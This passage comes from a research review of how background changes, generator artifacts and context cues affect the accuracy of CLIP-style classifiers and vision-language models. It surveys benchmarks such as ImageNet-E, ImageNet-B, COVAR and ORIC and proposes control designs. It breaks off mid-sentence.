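Li and colleagues tried a related fix, randomly replacing the backgrounds of objects while training a ResNet-50. They used the 8,781 ImageNet training photographs that had masks. Accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.0% on ImageNet and from 83.7% to 85.0% on ImageNet-E. The gain was slightly smaller on the edited pictures in ImageNet-E, which suggests that the training did not mainly reduce background sensitivity. However, the photographs with masks were less than 1% of the training set, so the network saw few replaced backgrounds.

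Two more training sets would give a clearer answer. The first would contain Stable Diffusion pictures of each object in its usual setting, which would make the network familiar with the generator but not with unusual backgrounds. The second would show objects in varied settings but come from a different generator. If the first set raised ImageNet-D accuracy to 25% and the second only to 12%, familiarity with the generator would be the better explanation.

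### Placebo edits

A placebo edit is similar in size to the test edit but should not affect the answer. Mohammad and Younis (2026) used placebo edits in *Shift-Reliance Alignment* to test models that answer questions about pictures. In their main experiment, they erased an object by inpainting, kept the things that usually appear with it, and asked the model whether the object was there. A model that relies on context will still tend to answer yes.

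For the placebo, they inpainted a patch of background about as large as the object and clear of all labelled objects. They made two placebos for each picture and tested two small models on 99 questions. They measured the effect in log-odds, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, where $p$ is the probability that the model answers yes. The placebos moved the log-odds by 0.32 to 0.41, and erasing the object moved them by 2.8 to 3.8. For a model that starts at 50%, a placebo would change the probability by 8 to 10 percentage points, while erasing the object would lower it to between 2% and 6%.

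Inpainting alone therefore had about a tenth of the effect of removing the object. This is reassuring for that experiment but less so for background tests, because removing an object should have a very large effect on a question about it, while changing the background usually has a much smaller effect on a classifier. A disturbance of 0.4 could be a tenth of the object-removal effect but half of the background effect. A background edit also regenerates most of the picture, so a placebo edit would have to regenerate just as much.

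Mohammad and Younis also found a more specific kind of trace. An object detector still found the erased object in 20 of 100 edited pictures, perhaps because a shadow or part of an outline remained. When they dropped those pictures, the average measure of reliance on context fell from 0.274 to 0.228, but the ranking of the 30 models stayed almost the same. Traces can thus inflate an effect by about a fifth with little change to the ranking. They can also affect some models much more than others. In ImageNet-E's round trip, the processing lowered CLIP's accuracy several times as much as it lowered that of supervised networks.

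Their tests on composites of birds and landscapes use a different control. They paste each bird onto two new backgrounds, one of the opposite type, such as land for a waterbird, and one of the same type. Xiao and colleagues used the same control for ImageNet-9, and it would work equally well with generated backgrounds.

### Regenerating the unedited pictures

Researchers can also deal with traces by putting them in both halves of the comparison. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models report what a picture shows or what is usually true. The team used Google's image generator Gemini to edit the pictures so that they contradicted expectations, for instance by giving a peacock three legs. Gemini also produced the ordinary pictures. When the team started from existing photographs, it asked Gemini to reproduce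 each scene with the same object, background, lighting and camera angle.

Qwen3-VL 32B answered 86.9% of the questions about ordinary pictures correctly. Its overall accuracy of 69.9% implies about 48% on the edited ones. General difficulty with Gemini's pictures can't explain this gap of nearly 39 points, because it would lower both scores. When the prompt included 16 solved examples, accuracy rose by 15 points on the edited pictures and hardly changed on the ordinary ones. Many of the edited pictures must therefore have contained enough readable evidence for a correct answer.

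The two halves match closely but not exactly. For spatial relations, Gemini first reproduced the photograph and then edited its own reproduction, so the edited pictures went through the generator once more than the ordinary ones. Reproducing the ordinary pictures a second time, with no requested change, would fix this.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also had two people label every picture without knowing the intended answer, and kept a picture only if both chose that answer and found no quality problems. Only 510 of the 936 edited pictures (54.5%) passed. The pass rate ranged from 36% for the number of legs to 90% for the shape of traffic signs. Checks like these remove pictures with visible faults, but not those with traces of the generator that people can't see. The checks also bias the set towards the kinds of edits the generator does well.

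The experiment concerns legs, colours, shapes and positions, so it does not estimate background sensitivity. Its method applies directly to backgrounds, though. A researcher would compare a generated beach background with a generated copy of the original pasture, and leave the original photograph out of the main comparison.

### Do traces change what a model represents?

In *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?*, Yashwante, Abrahamyan and colleagues (2026) studied how inpainting affects captions. They hid or degraded the centre of each picture, restored it with versions of Stable Diffusion, and captioned the original and restored pictures with the same model. In one example, the caption changed from "a man in a blue shirt" to "a woman in a blue shirt". In another, it changed from a blue and white plane to a blue truck with a tail.

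Captions were generally better when the restored picture was closer to the original, by pixel error or by LPIPS, the measure based on an image network's responses. Blanking out the centre harmed the captions more than blurring it. These results don't isolate the effect of traces, because a generator given only the surroundings of a blank square has to fill it with new content. If it replaced a man with a woman, a new caption that mentioned a woman was correct.

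Their analysis of a vision transformer is more informative for background tests. They compared the network's attention over the patches of the original and restored pictures. The differences grew towards the later layers and were larger in the restored centre than in the surrounding area, which stayed comparatively stable. If faint traces across the whole picture were the main disturbance, the surroundings should have changed more. Most of the change seems to come from the new content and the joins around it, at least for this network, which is not a CLIP model.

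For CLIP, the question is whether traces move a picture's embedding, and in which direction. If processing moves the embedding from $e$ to $e + v$, and $t_a$ and $t_b$ are the text embeddings of labels $a$ and $b$, the lead of $a$ over $b$ changes by

$$v \cdot (t_a - t_b)$$

ignoring a small correction for the embedding's length. A simple detector could separate real pictures from generated ones if $v$ pointed in roughly the same direction for all of them. That alone would not cause any labelling errors. The label changes only if $v$ also favours $b$ over $a$ by more than $a$'s original lead. If "goldfish" leads "tench" by 0.01, a shift of 0.005 towards "tench" does nothing and a shift of 0.015 causes an error. Evidence that CLIP's features separate real from generated pictures would therefore show that traces *could* matter, but not that they do.

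A researcher could use the ImageNet-E pictures to test directly whether the generator leaves a shared trace that causes the failures. This would involve embedding each original and its round-trip copy, calculating the average shift between them, and subtracting that shift from the copies' embeddings. If CLIP's accuracy then rose from 75% to nearly 80%, a shared trace would explain the loss. If it stayed near 75%, the cause would be something particular to each picture, such as altered coral behind a fish.

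### A design that combines the controls

A better background test would generate three backgrounds for each photograph and paste the original object into each. The first is a regenerated version of the original background. The second, the placebo, is a new background of the same kind, such as a different pasture for a cow. The third is a different kind of background, such as a beach for the cow. The accuracies below are invented to show the calculation.

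| Version | What it adds | CLIP (%) | Supervised classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | – | 80.0 | 95.0 |
| Same background, regenerated | Traces of the generator | 76.5 | 94.2 |
| New background of the same kind | Different details | 75.0 | 93.4 |
| New setting | An unusual scene | 66.0 | 87.0 |

CLIP loses 14.0 points in total, of which 3.5 are lost when the generator reproduces the old background, 1.5 when the details change and 9.0 when the cow moves to the beach. The supervised classifier loses 8.0 points, 6.4 of them in the last step. Without the controls, CLIP would seem to lose 6.0 points more than the classifier because of the background. Comparing only the last step reduces this difference to 2.6 points.

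Such a difference needs many photographs. Suppose there are 4,000, and the move from the pasture to the beach flips 20% of CLIP's answers between right and wrong and 10% of the classifier's. The standard errors of the two drops are then

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.20 - 0.09^2}}{\sqrt{4000}} \approx 0.0069 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sqrt{0.10 - 0.064^2}}{\sqrt{4000}} \approx 0.0049$$

or about 0.7 and 0.5 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.85 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 4.3 points. With 1,000 photographs, the interval would include zero.

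The models being tested should not help choose the photographs. People who don't know which version they are looking at should check the pictures. If one version fails, the researcher should drop all versions of that photograph so that every row contains the same animals. If 54.5% of the sets passed, as with the edited pictures of Wang, Wu and colleagues, the researcher would need about 7,300 photographs to end up with 4,000.

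The design still assumes that the generator leaves equally strong traces on a pasture and on a beach. Running the regenerated pasture through the generator again would show how much extra traces matter. If CLIP's accuracy fell only from 76.5% to 76.0%, slightly stronger traces on the beach could hardly explain a loss of 9 points, but if it fell to 72%, they plausibly could. A second check would be to repeat the whole test with an unrelated generator. If changing the regenerated pasture to a beach lowered CLIP's accuracy by 9.0 points with one generator and 8.5 with the other, the beach itself would be the likely cause. If the drops were 9.0 and 3.0 points, much of the loss would depend on the generator.

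## Why do large pretrained models still fail?

Large pretrained models usually lose less accuracy on new backgrounds than small ones, but size alone explains little of the difference. Smaller patches, higher resolution and fine-tuning on labelled photographs go with larger improvements. There are five main explanations for the losses that remain:

1. Captions describe whole scenes, so a model trained on them keeps the scene in its embedding.
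2. A single embedding mixes the object with its surroundings.
3. The background suggests another label on the list.
4. Some combinations of object and background are rare in training.
5. Zero-shot labels win by such thin margins that any disturbance can change them.

### Size, resolution and training on ImageNet-E

The table gives accuracy drops on ImageNet-E for busier backgrounds (λ = 20) and for backgrounds taken at random from other photographs.

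| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Drop, busier | Drop, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 74.1 | 18.6 | 26.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 80.0 | 15.3 | 20.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.6 | 14.5 | 18.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 88.0 | 12.3 | 16.1 |
| CLIP RN50x64 | 85.7 | 10.8 | 13.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels, fine-tuned | 97.0 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 97.1 | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| EfficientNet-B7 Noisy Student | 97.4 | 6.1 | 9.2 |
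| EfficientNet-L2 Noisy Student | 97.6 | 4.1 | 6.9 |

Among CLIP's zero-shot transformers, the drop on busier backgrounds shrinks from 18.6 to 12.3 points. Halving the patch width from 32 to 16 pixels, with the network otherwise the same size, reduces it by 3.4 points. Moving to ViT-L/14, which has more than three times as many parameters and slightly smaller patches, reduces it by only 0.8 points, which could be chance. Raising the resolution from 224 to 336 pixels accounts for the other 2.2 points.

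Li and colleagues suspect that CLIP loses more than a supervised network of the same design because it uses some of its capacity to handle paintings, sketches and other unusual images. A larger CLIP should then catch up, but zero-shot ViT-L/14 still lost 14.5 points, compared with 8.4 for the much smaller supervised ViT-B/16.

Fine-tuning on ImageNet halved the drop for the 336-pixel ViT-L/14, from 12.3 to 6.2 points. It helped ViT-B/16 less, reducing its drop from 15.3 to 11.8 points. With adversarial backgrounds, the fine-tuned ViT-B/16 lost 38 points, compared with 36 for the zero-shot version.

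EfficientNet-L2 Noisy Student, a very large convolutional network, had the smallest drop. In Noisy Student training, a teacher network labels about 300 million unlabelled photographs, and a student network learns from those labels while added noise makes the task harder. This training barely changed the drop for the small EfficientNet-B0, from 10.7 to 10.5 points, but reduced it from 7.2 to 6.1 for the larger B7. Li and colleagues did not test an L2 without this training, so their results don't show how much of its small drop is due to size and how much to the additional data.

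### Other pretrained models on ImageNet-B

The kind of pretraining also matters on ImageNet-B. The table compares CLIP with EVA-CLIP and DINOv2, which learns from 142 million photographs without labels or captions. DeiT-B is a Base-size vision transformer trained only on ImageNet.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Drop, colour | Drop, texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 81.6 | 18.5 | 19.3 |
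| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 88.6 | 17.2 | 19.5 |
| EVA-CLIP B/16 | 90.2 | 14.0 | 15.8 |
| EVA-CLIP L/14 | 93.7 | 10.1 | 11.2 |
| EVA-CLIP E/14+ | 95.8 | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| DeiT-B | 99.4 | 8.3 | 12.7 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 97.2 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 98.6 | 5.3 | 6.1 |

EVA-CLIP B/16 and CLIP ViT-L/14 start within two points of each other, but the smaller EVA-CLIP model loses about three points less. EVA-CLIP changed both the training method and the data, so this comparison can't show which change helped.

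Malik and colleagues attribute DINOv2's results partly to its large curated collection of photographs. But they used versions of DINOv2 fine-tuned on ImageNet, which makes DeiT-B a fairer comparison than zero-shot CLIP. DINOv2's advantage over DeiT-B was under one point with colour edits and 4.6 points with texture edits. Among the "Small" versions, DINOv2 did worse than DeiT with colour edits, dropping 12.9 points while DeiT dropped 9.8.

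DINOv2's advantage is much larger on adversarial backgrounds, where the Base version lost 25 points and DeiT-B lost 64. Malik and colleagues aimed the attack at a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and DeiT-B may share more of that network's weaknesses because it was trained only on the same images.

They also tested DINOv2 with registers, extra tokens the network can use to store information about the whole picture. Registers reduced the colour drop of the "Large" version from 5.3 to 4.5 points and raised its accuracy on adversarial backgrounds from 81% to 85%.

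More labelled data can help too. Zhang and colleagues found that pretraining a ConvNeXt on ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, improved its accuracy on ImageNet-D. Replacing a ViT with a Swin or ConvNeXt network trained only on ImageNet also improved accuracy on unusual backgrounds, but slightly lowered it on unusual textures and materials.

### Larger models still make background-driven errors

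Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 CLIP-style models, including Google's SigLIP and SigLIP 2, on COVAR. The SigLIP models learn to judge whether each image-text pair matches on its own, whereas CLIP compares each pair with the rest of the batch. LAION-2B, DataComp-1B and DFN-5B are datasets of image-text pairs, and the number in each name is the dataset's size in billions of pairs.

The paper reports the share of errors that its attribution method traces to the background, and the table converts that share into a percentage of all pictures. In the small-object pictures, the generator extended the scene around the object by up to eight times.

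| Model and training data | Accuracy, new backgrounds (%) | Background-driven errors (% of pictures) | Accuracy, small objects (%) | Background-driven errors, small objects (% of pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 47.9 | 7.3 | 22.1 | 29.8 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 52.2 | 7.5 | 25.0 | 25.4 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 56.5 | 7.4 | 28.3 | 21.6 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 59.7 | 6.8 | 30.1 | 24.8 |
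| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 61.6 | 6.8 | 33.5 | 21.7 |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp-1B | 55.8 | 10.4 | 24.2 | 38.4 |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp-1B | 55.7 | 6.3 | 27.2 | 22.2 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32 | 54.8 | 16.3 | 25.6 | 34.0 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16, 384 pixels | 64.1 | 7.1 | 37.8 | 22.9 |
| ViT-H/14, 378 pixels, DFN-5B | 65.2 | 5.5 | 39.3 | 18.5 |

OpenAI's ViT-L/14 is almost nine points more accurate on new backgrounds than its ViT-B/32, but both make background-driven errors on about 7% of pictures. Because ViT-L/14 makes fewer errors overall, the background-driven share is higher, at 17.1% compared with 14.0%. Almost all the gain came from a drop, from 25% of pictures to 17%, in errors that the method traces to an object and that are not confusions between similar classes. The models trained on LAION-2B follow the same pattern. ViT-bigG has about six times as many parameters as ViT-L but makes background-driven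 errors just as often.

Agarwal and colleagues offer only thin evidence for their conclusion that curated training data such as DataComp-1B reduces reliance on the background. Among the four ViT-L/14 models at 224 pixels, the background-driven share was 15.7% with either DataComp-1B or DFN-2B, 16.9% with LAION-2B and 17.1% with OpenAI's data. The ViT-B/32 trained on DataComp-1B had one of the highest shares of all, at 23.6%.

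### Captions describe whole scenes

CLIP's training rewards embeddings that record the scene. Suppose a batch contains one photograph captioned "a cow on a beach" and another captioned "a cow in a field". If the image embeddings record only the cow, CLIP can't match each photograph to its own caption. Training a classifier on the label "cow" doesn't require it to tell the two photographs apart.

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested whether an embedding is roughly the sum of an object and a background. They pasted random objects onto random scenes to make 300,000 composites. They then embedded the object alone ($v_a$), the background alone ($v_b$) and the composite ($v_{ab}$), scaled each embedding to length 1, and computed

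$$S = \frac{v_{ab}\cdot(v_a+v_b)}{\|v_a+v_b\|}$$

A score of 1 means the composite's embedding points in exactly the same direction as the sum. Among ViT-B/16 models, the average score was 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP, 0.75 for a network trained on ImageNet-21K and 0.66 for DINOv2. Zaazou and Thomas conclude that CLIP and SigLIP 2 strongly encode the background, which may account for their background errors.

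The score is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network that ignored backgrounds completely could also score highly. Its composite embedding would equal $v_a$, and the score would be

$$S = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

where $c$ is the similarity between the object's embedding and the background's. This gives 0.71 if the two are unrelated, 0.82 if $c$ is 0.35 and 0.91 if $c$ is 0.66. Zaazou and Thomas themselves note that natural images occupy only a narrow cone of the embedding space, so even unrelated images have fairly similar embeddings. The high scores could partly reflect that narrowness.

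A second experiment gives better evidence. Zaazou and Thomas pasted one object onto many backgrounds and averaged the embeddings of the resulting images. As they added backgrounds, the average became more similar to the text for the object and less similar to the text for any background. A single image's embedding must therefore contain information about its background.

They also retrained the network to map each object, on any background, to that object's average embedding. They tested this on Waterbirds, the pasted-bird test, measuring accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. By this measure, zero-shot CLIP scored 51.3% and SigLIP 2 scored 50.9%. After retraining, a simple classifier built on the embeddings scored over 90%, even though every waterbird in the classifier's training data was on water. Evidently, much of the background information can be removed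 without losing the information needed to identify the bird. Part of the improvement may come from the network's exposure to pasted birds during retraining.

*SegDebias* (2025) reports a related pattern in 1,500 images from Waterbirds and from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. CLIP embedded each image both whole and with its target region removed, and the two versions tended to favour the same class. This fits the idea that the rest of the image influences CLIP's answer, but the pattern could also arise without that influence if most waterbirds in the sample were on water.

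Li and colleagues' results for networks fine-tuned on ImageNet help isolate the effect of captions, because all the networks use the ViT-B architecture and were trained on the same labels in their final stage.

| Pretraining before ImageNet labels | Original accuracy (%) | Drop, busier |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (images and captions) | 93.7 | 11.8 |
| None (labels from the start) | 95.4 | 8.4 |
| MoCo-v3 (matching altered views of one image) | 95.7 | 7.3 |
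| SimMIM (filling in hidden patches) | 96.1 | 6.8 |
| MAE (filling in hidden patches) | 96.1 | 6.2 |

The network pretrained with CLIP was more sensitive to backgrounds than the one with no pretraining, as expected from the caption explanation. The gap could also be partly due to differences in how long and how carefully each network was fine-tuned.

Training on captions can't fully explain the drops, because the networks trained without them also lost 6 to 8 points. It doesn't always lead to a large drop either, since the largest EVA-CLIP model lost 7.5 points with coloured backgrounds, slightly less than DeiT-B.

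Naming the colourful background in the class descriptions recovered much of the EVA-CLIP model's loss, which might seem to support the caption explanation. But if the text embedding simply gained the same background part $t_b$ for every label, every score would rise by the same amount and the ranking would not change. The ranking can change because CLIP-style models rescale each text embedding to length 1. For an image embedding $e$ and a label embedding $t_c$, the new score is

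$$\frac{e\cdot t_c + e\cdot t_b}{\sqrt{2+2\,t_c\cdot t_b}}$$

The denominator is larger for labels that resemble the background, which lowers their scores relative to other labels. Suppose a picture of a fish has a similarity of 0.25 to "fish", 0.26 to "balloon" and 0.20 to the text describing its colourful background. If "fish" has a similarity of 0.5 to the background text and "balloon" 0.7, the new scores are 0.260 for "fish" and 0.249 for "balloon", so the answer changes from "balloon" to "fish". A real text encoder doesn't combine words this simply, but naming the background could work in a similar way, by penalising labels that resemble it.

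### One embedding mixes object and background

If CLIP's single embedding were a plain average over patches, an object that filled 5% of the picture would contribute only 5% of the embedding. Real networks weight patches by attention, so an object can contribute more than its share of the area. The explanation still predicts more background errors for small objects and for coarse patches, which often contain both object and background.

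The small-object pictures in COVAR fit the first prediction. For every model in the table, background-driven errors were two to four times as common in these pictures as in those with only a new background. In one case, CLIP recognised an African elephant on a railway track, but labelled it "freight car" after the scene was extended and the elephant became smaller.

Small objects also lose detail, which could cause errors without any mixing. If this were the main problem, higher resolution should help a lot, but accuracy on small objects rose by only 3.5 points for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 when resolution went from 224 to 336 pixels, and fell by 1.4 points for SigLIP 2 when it went from 384 to 512. This favours the mixing explanation, unless extending the scenes had already reduced the detail in the image files.

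The evidence on patch size is mixed, although Agarwal and colleagues conclude that smaller patches consistently reduce reliance on the background. With DataComp-1B, the two patch sizes gave almost equal accuracy on new backgrounds, but the background caused 23.6% of errors with 32-pixel patches and 14.2% with 16-pixel ones. With OpenAI's models, the shares were 14.0% for 32-pixel patches and 15.6% for 16-pixel ones. OpenAI's smaller patches had the lower share only on small objects.

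The attribution method may also exaggerate the effect of coarse patches. The ViT-B/32 trained on DataComp-1B has only 64 patches, so each of the method's seven groups contains about nine. A small animal may share a group with the grass around it, which would make an error about the animal look as if the background caused it.

Accuracy drops avoid that problem and suggest that patches do matter. CLIP's ViT-B/32 and ResNet-101 had the same training data and resolution, and were about equally accurate on the original ImageNet-E photographs, at 74.1% and 73.4%. With busier backgrounds, the ViT lost 18.6 points and the ResNet 14.4. On ImageNet-B's coloured backgrounds, the ViT lost 22.5 points and the ResNet 18.1. A ResNet's small overlapping filters can follow an outline more closely than the ViT's 32-pixel square patches. The two designs also differ in other ways, so patch size is a plausible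 but unproven cause of the gap.

On COVAR's new backgrounds, accuracy on the barn spider class fell by about 80% for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 but only about 20% for ViT-B/16. Patch size may explain the difference, since a 32-pixel patch that contains a spider's leg is mostly background.

CLIP does worse than supervised networks, but mixing can't explain why, because supervised networks also reduce a picture to one vector. When Li and colleagues shrank animals to a tenth of the picture, CLIP ViT-B/16 lost 12.7 points and the supervised ViT-B/16 lost 4.0, although both models divide the picture into the same number of patches.

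### The background suggests another label

Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, describe how a background can change CLIP's answer. They split the image embedding into an object part $o$, a background part $b$ and an interaction between them, which they expect to be small for unfamiliar combinations. Leaving out the interaction, the lead of the right label $t_r$ over a wrong label $t_w$ is

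$$\delta = o\cdot(t_r-t_w) - b\cdot(t_w-t_r)$$

CLIP's answer is wrong when $\delta$, the correct label's lead over another label, is negative. If a plunger's shape puts "plunger" 0.015 ahead of "tennis racket" but the badminton court behind it shifts the scores by 0.020 towards "tennis racket", $\delta$ is −0.005 and CLIP answers "tennis racket".

ImageNet-D contains this same mistake, and COVAR has a similar one, where a barn spider on a beach was mistaken for a crab. The ImageNet photographs closest to an ImageNet-D picture by CLIP's measure also sometimes showed an object typical of that picture's background. A background can therefore shift a picture's embedding towards objects that aren't in the picture.

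Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, measured such mistakes in videos of a person performing one action against the background of another. CLIP and SigLIP 2 work on single images, so they received only the middle frame and chose among 400 actions. Slow-Only takes video as input.

| Model | Person's action (% of clips) | Background's action (% of clips) |
|---|---|---|
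| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 4.32 | 15.07 |
| SigLIP 2 | 4.06 | 20.01 |
| Slow-Only, a supervised video classifier | 11.71 | 26.24 |

Random guessing would pick each action 0.25% of the time, so the background clearly biases predictions toward the action that matches it. SigLIP 2 chose the background's action more often than CLIP did, although it is newer. The supervised classifier chose it even more often, which shows that the problem isn't specific to training on captions.

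The effect depends on how distinctive the background is. CLIP predicted "presenting weather forecast" for 89% of clips with a weather studio behind the person, and "decorating the christmas tree" for 75% of clips with that background. It never predicted "playing clarinet" for clips with a clarinet player's background, since people play the clarinet in many places.

These results overstate how sensitive models would be to backgrounds when recognising objects. An action is hard to recognise from a single frame, and CLIP recognised only 5.8% of actions that people mimed without the usual scene. Many of the backgrounds also contain the object that defines the action, so a model that answers "cleaning toilet" when there is a toilet in the picture has correctly identified part of the scene.

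Accuracy can drop sharply even when the new background doesn't suggest a rival label. A vivid red background suggests no obvious ImageNet class, but it lowered the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 by 16 points on ImageNet-B. Blanking out the background lowered the CLIP models' accuracy by nearly as much on average. In the formula, both edits shrink the right label's lead by removing a background that had favoured that label.

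### Some combinations are rare in training

Peng and colleagues also argue that CLIP's training strengthens the link between an object and a scene according to how often they appear together. They measure this with pointwise mutual information,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,z)=\log\frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)}$$

where $p(x,z)$ is the share of training pictures that contain both object $x$ and scene $z$. Suppose that out of a million pictures, 10,000 show cows, 50,000 show pastures and 50,000 show beaches. If cows and scenes were unrelated, 500 pictures would show a cow on a pasture and 500 a cow on a beach. If the real numbers are 5,000 and 50, the PMI is 2.3 for the pasture and −2.3 for the beach. The cow on the beach then loses the support that the pasture would have given it, and gets no help from the interaction term.

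This would help explain why larger collections bring limited gains. A collection with five times as many pictures of the same kind would contain five times as many cows on beaches and five times as many on pastures, so the PMI would stay the same. On COVAR, background-driven errors affected 7.4% of pictures for the ViT-L/14 model trained on OpenAI's 400 million pairs and 6.8% for the one trained on the 2 billion pairs of LAION-2B. The two collections differ in more than size, so the comparison is only suggestive.

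Peng and colleagues provide direct evidence by testing CLIP on a set of photographs balanced between men and women. The gap in accuracy between men and women varied with the object in the scene and correlated with how often that object appears with each gender in the training data. This correlation could have other causes, such as differences in how clearly the photographs show the people.

Changing the training data is a stronger test. Zhou and colleagues pasted the people from their training videos onto unrelated scenes and trained the Slow-Only classifier on both the original and edited videos. On a smaller test with 50 actions, the classifier then chose the background's action in 14.4% of clips, down from 23.4%, and the person's action in 14.7%, up from 9.6%. Its accuracy on ordinary videos fell from 49.9% to 46.6%, as we would expect if it relied less on backgrounds that were often helpful.

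So the combinations of foreground and background in the training data affect background errors, at least in a supervised video classifier. Some of the gain may come from training on clips with pasted people, because the test clips were composites too.

### Zero-shot labels win by thin margins

If thin margins are the cause, zero-shot CLIP should lose more accuracy than a supervised network after every kind of edit, including edits unrelated to the scene.

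Li and colleagues' results fit that prediction. The table compares CLIP ViT-B/16 with the supervised network of the same design.

| Edit | Drop, zero-shot CLIP | Drop, supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Busier background | 15.3 | 8.4 |
| Animal shrunk to 10% of the picture | 12.7 | 4.0 |
| Animal shrunk to 5% of the picture | 25.3 | 14.5 |
| Animal rotated | 21.6 | 15.0 |

CLIP also lost more in the round trip, where no change is requested, so its extra loss on new backgrounds is at least partly due to a general fragility. Fine-tuning the 336-pixel ViT-L/14 supports this, because it reduced the drop from busier backgrounds and also the drops from shrinking animals to 5% of the picture (19.9 to 11.0 points) and rotating them (16.2 to 11.0 points).

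Thin margins explain the results for ViT-B/16 less well. Fine-tuning halved its round-trip loss, but its accuracy drop from rotation stayed at about 22 points, and most of its drop from background changes remained. Either its margins were still too thin for larger changes, or the edits moved its embeddings further than the supervised network's.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

Accuracy doesn't show whether a model failed because the correct label had a small lead or because the new background shifted the embedding a lot. Suppose the correct label leads by 0.010 in one model and 0.020 in another, and a new background lowers those leads by 0.012 and 0.022. Both models now make an error, the first because its lead was small and the second because the background moved its embedding further. A researcher could separate these cases by recording the lead before and after each edit.

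A supervised classifier's scores aren't similarities, but its leads could be compared with CLIP's by expressing both as log-odds between two labels. CLIP multiplies its similarities by about 100 before turning them into probabilities, so a lead of 0.01 is a difference of 1 in log-odds and makes a label about 2.7 times as likely as its rival. If new backgrounds shifted the log-odds equally in CLIP and the supervised network, CLIP's small leads would explain its larger drop. If the shifts were larger in CLIP, its embedding would depend more on the background.

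It is also hard to tell whether a background causes an error because it suggests a rival label or because it rarely appears with the object. A badminton court behind a plunger could cause an error for either reason. A glacier is just as unusual a background for a plunger, but it suggests no household object. Pasting the same plunger onto several bathrooms, glaciers and badminton courts would show how much accuracy falls when the background is unusual but suggests no rival label. If CLIP labelled 90% of the plungers correctly in bathrooms, 80% on glaciers and 55% on badminton courts, about 10 points of the drop would come from the unusual background and another 25 from the rival label the court suggests.

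## Do models that answer questions about images depend on context too?

Context also affects models that answer questions about images, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the question. In a multimodal chat model, an image encoder, often a relative of CLIP, turns the picture into features, and a language model uses them to write the answer. Context can influence the answer through both components. The encoder may mix the object with its surroundings, as CLIP does, and the language model has learned from text that kitchens contain ovens and skateboards have wheels.

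Zero-shot CLIP has to pick a label from a list, whereas a user can ask a chat model whether a picture contains a train. The chat model can miss a train because the train is in an office, or report a ball that isn't there because the picture shows a baseball field. GPT-5 made both errors. A model that answers yes more readily will miss fewer objects but report more absent ones, so a test that measures only one of these errors is hard to interpret.

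### Measuring both errors

Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, measured both errors on real photographs from COCO. To find objects in odd places, they gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects in a photograph, asked whether a smaller object was likely to be there too, and kept the smaller objects for which the answer was no. To find absent objects that the scene suggests, they used CLIP to score how well each absent object fit a similar photograph. These methods produced 1,000 questions about present objects and 1,000 about absent ones.

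| Model | Present objects missed (%) | Absent objects reported (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.1 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25.5 | 15.3 |
| InternVL3-9B | 28.5 | 17.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 18.5 | 32.4 |
| GLM-4v-9B | 61.8 | 8.4 |

The paper's own table implies 11.4% for GPT-5's false reports, but its other figures for GPT-5 fit only 13.4%.

GPT-5 missed more objects than the much older LLaVA-1.6, mostly because it says yes less readily. Signal detection theory separates this caution from the ability to tell present objects from absent ones. If $H$ is the share of present objects a model reports, $F$ the share of absent objects it reports, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution, then

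$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

measures the ability alone. It is 1.66 for GPT-5, 1.68 for Qwen3-VL and 1.35 for LLaVA-1.6. On this model, if GPT-5 said yes as readily as LLaVA-1.6, it would miss about 15% of the present objects and report 27% of the absent ones, fewer errors of both kinds.

The questions may also be biased against GPT-5. It helped choose the objects that are present in the images, so questions about those objects contradict its expectations. Similarly, ImageNet-D contains the images that its surrogate models got wrong.

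Some of the missed objects were small. Li, Ling and colleagues therefore compared objects in odd places with objects of similar size in POPE, an older test that doesn't seek out odd combinations. GPT-5 still found 10 to 17 percentage points fewer of the objects in odd places. In a smaller experiment, they changed the object named in each of 50 questions but kept the photographs the same. In 25 questions, they replaced an object that was in the photograph and suited the scene with another that was also there but suited it less. In the other 25, they replaced an absent object with another absent one that the scene suggested more strongly. GPT-5's score fell from 100% to about 61%. However, the new objects that were present could have been harder to see.

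In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) looked for the cues that lead models to miss objects that are present and to report objects that are absent. They used GPT-4 to list up to 32 things that often appear with each object, and a detector to sort real photographs by whether they contained each of those things. GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of COCO objects with the strongest cue present and 67.6% without it. It also reported absent objects 26 times as often when the cue was present.

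Both figures come from the cue with the largest effect for each object, so a typical cue has a smaller effect. A ratio can also be large because the starting rate is tiny. For example, an increase from 0.1% to 2.6% would be 26-fold, the same as an increase from 0.5% to 13%.

### Ranking models by their reliance on context

In October 2026, Mohammad and Younis used their erased-object test to rank 30 open models by how readily they report an object that the scene suggests. They asked each model about the object erased from each of 100 COCO photographs and, as a control, about an unrelated absent object in the same edited photograph. A model's context reliance is the difference

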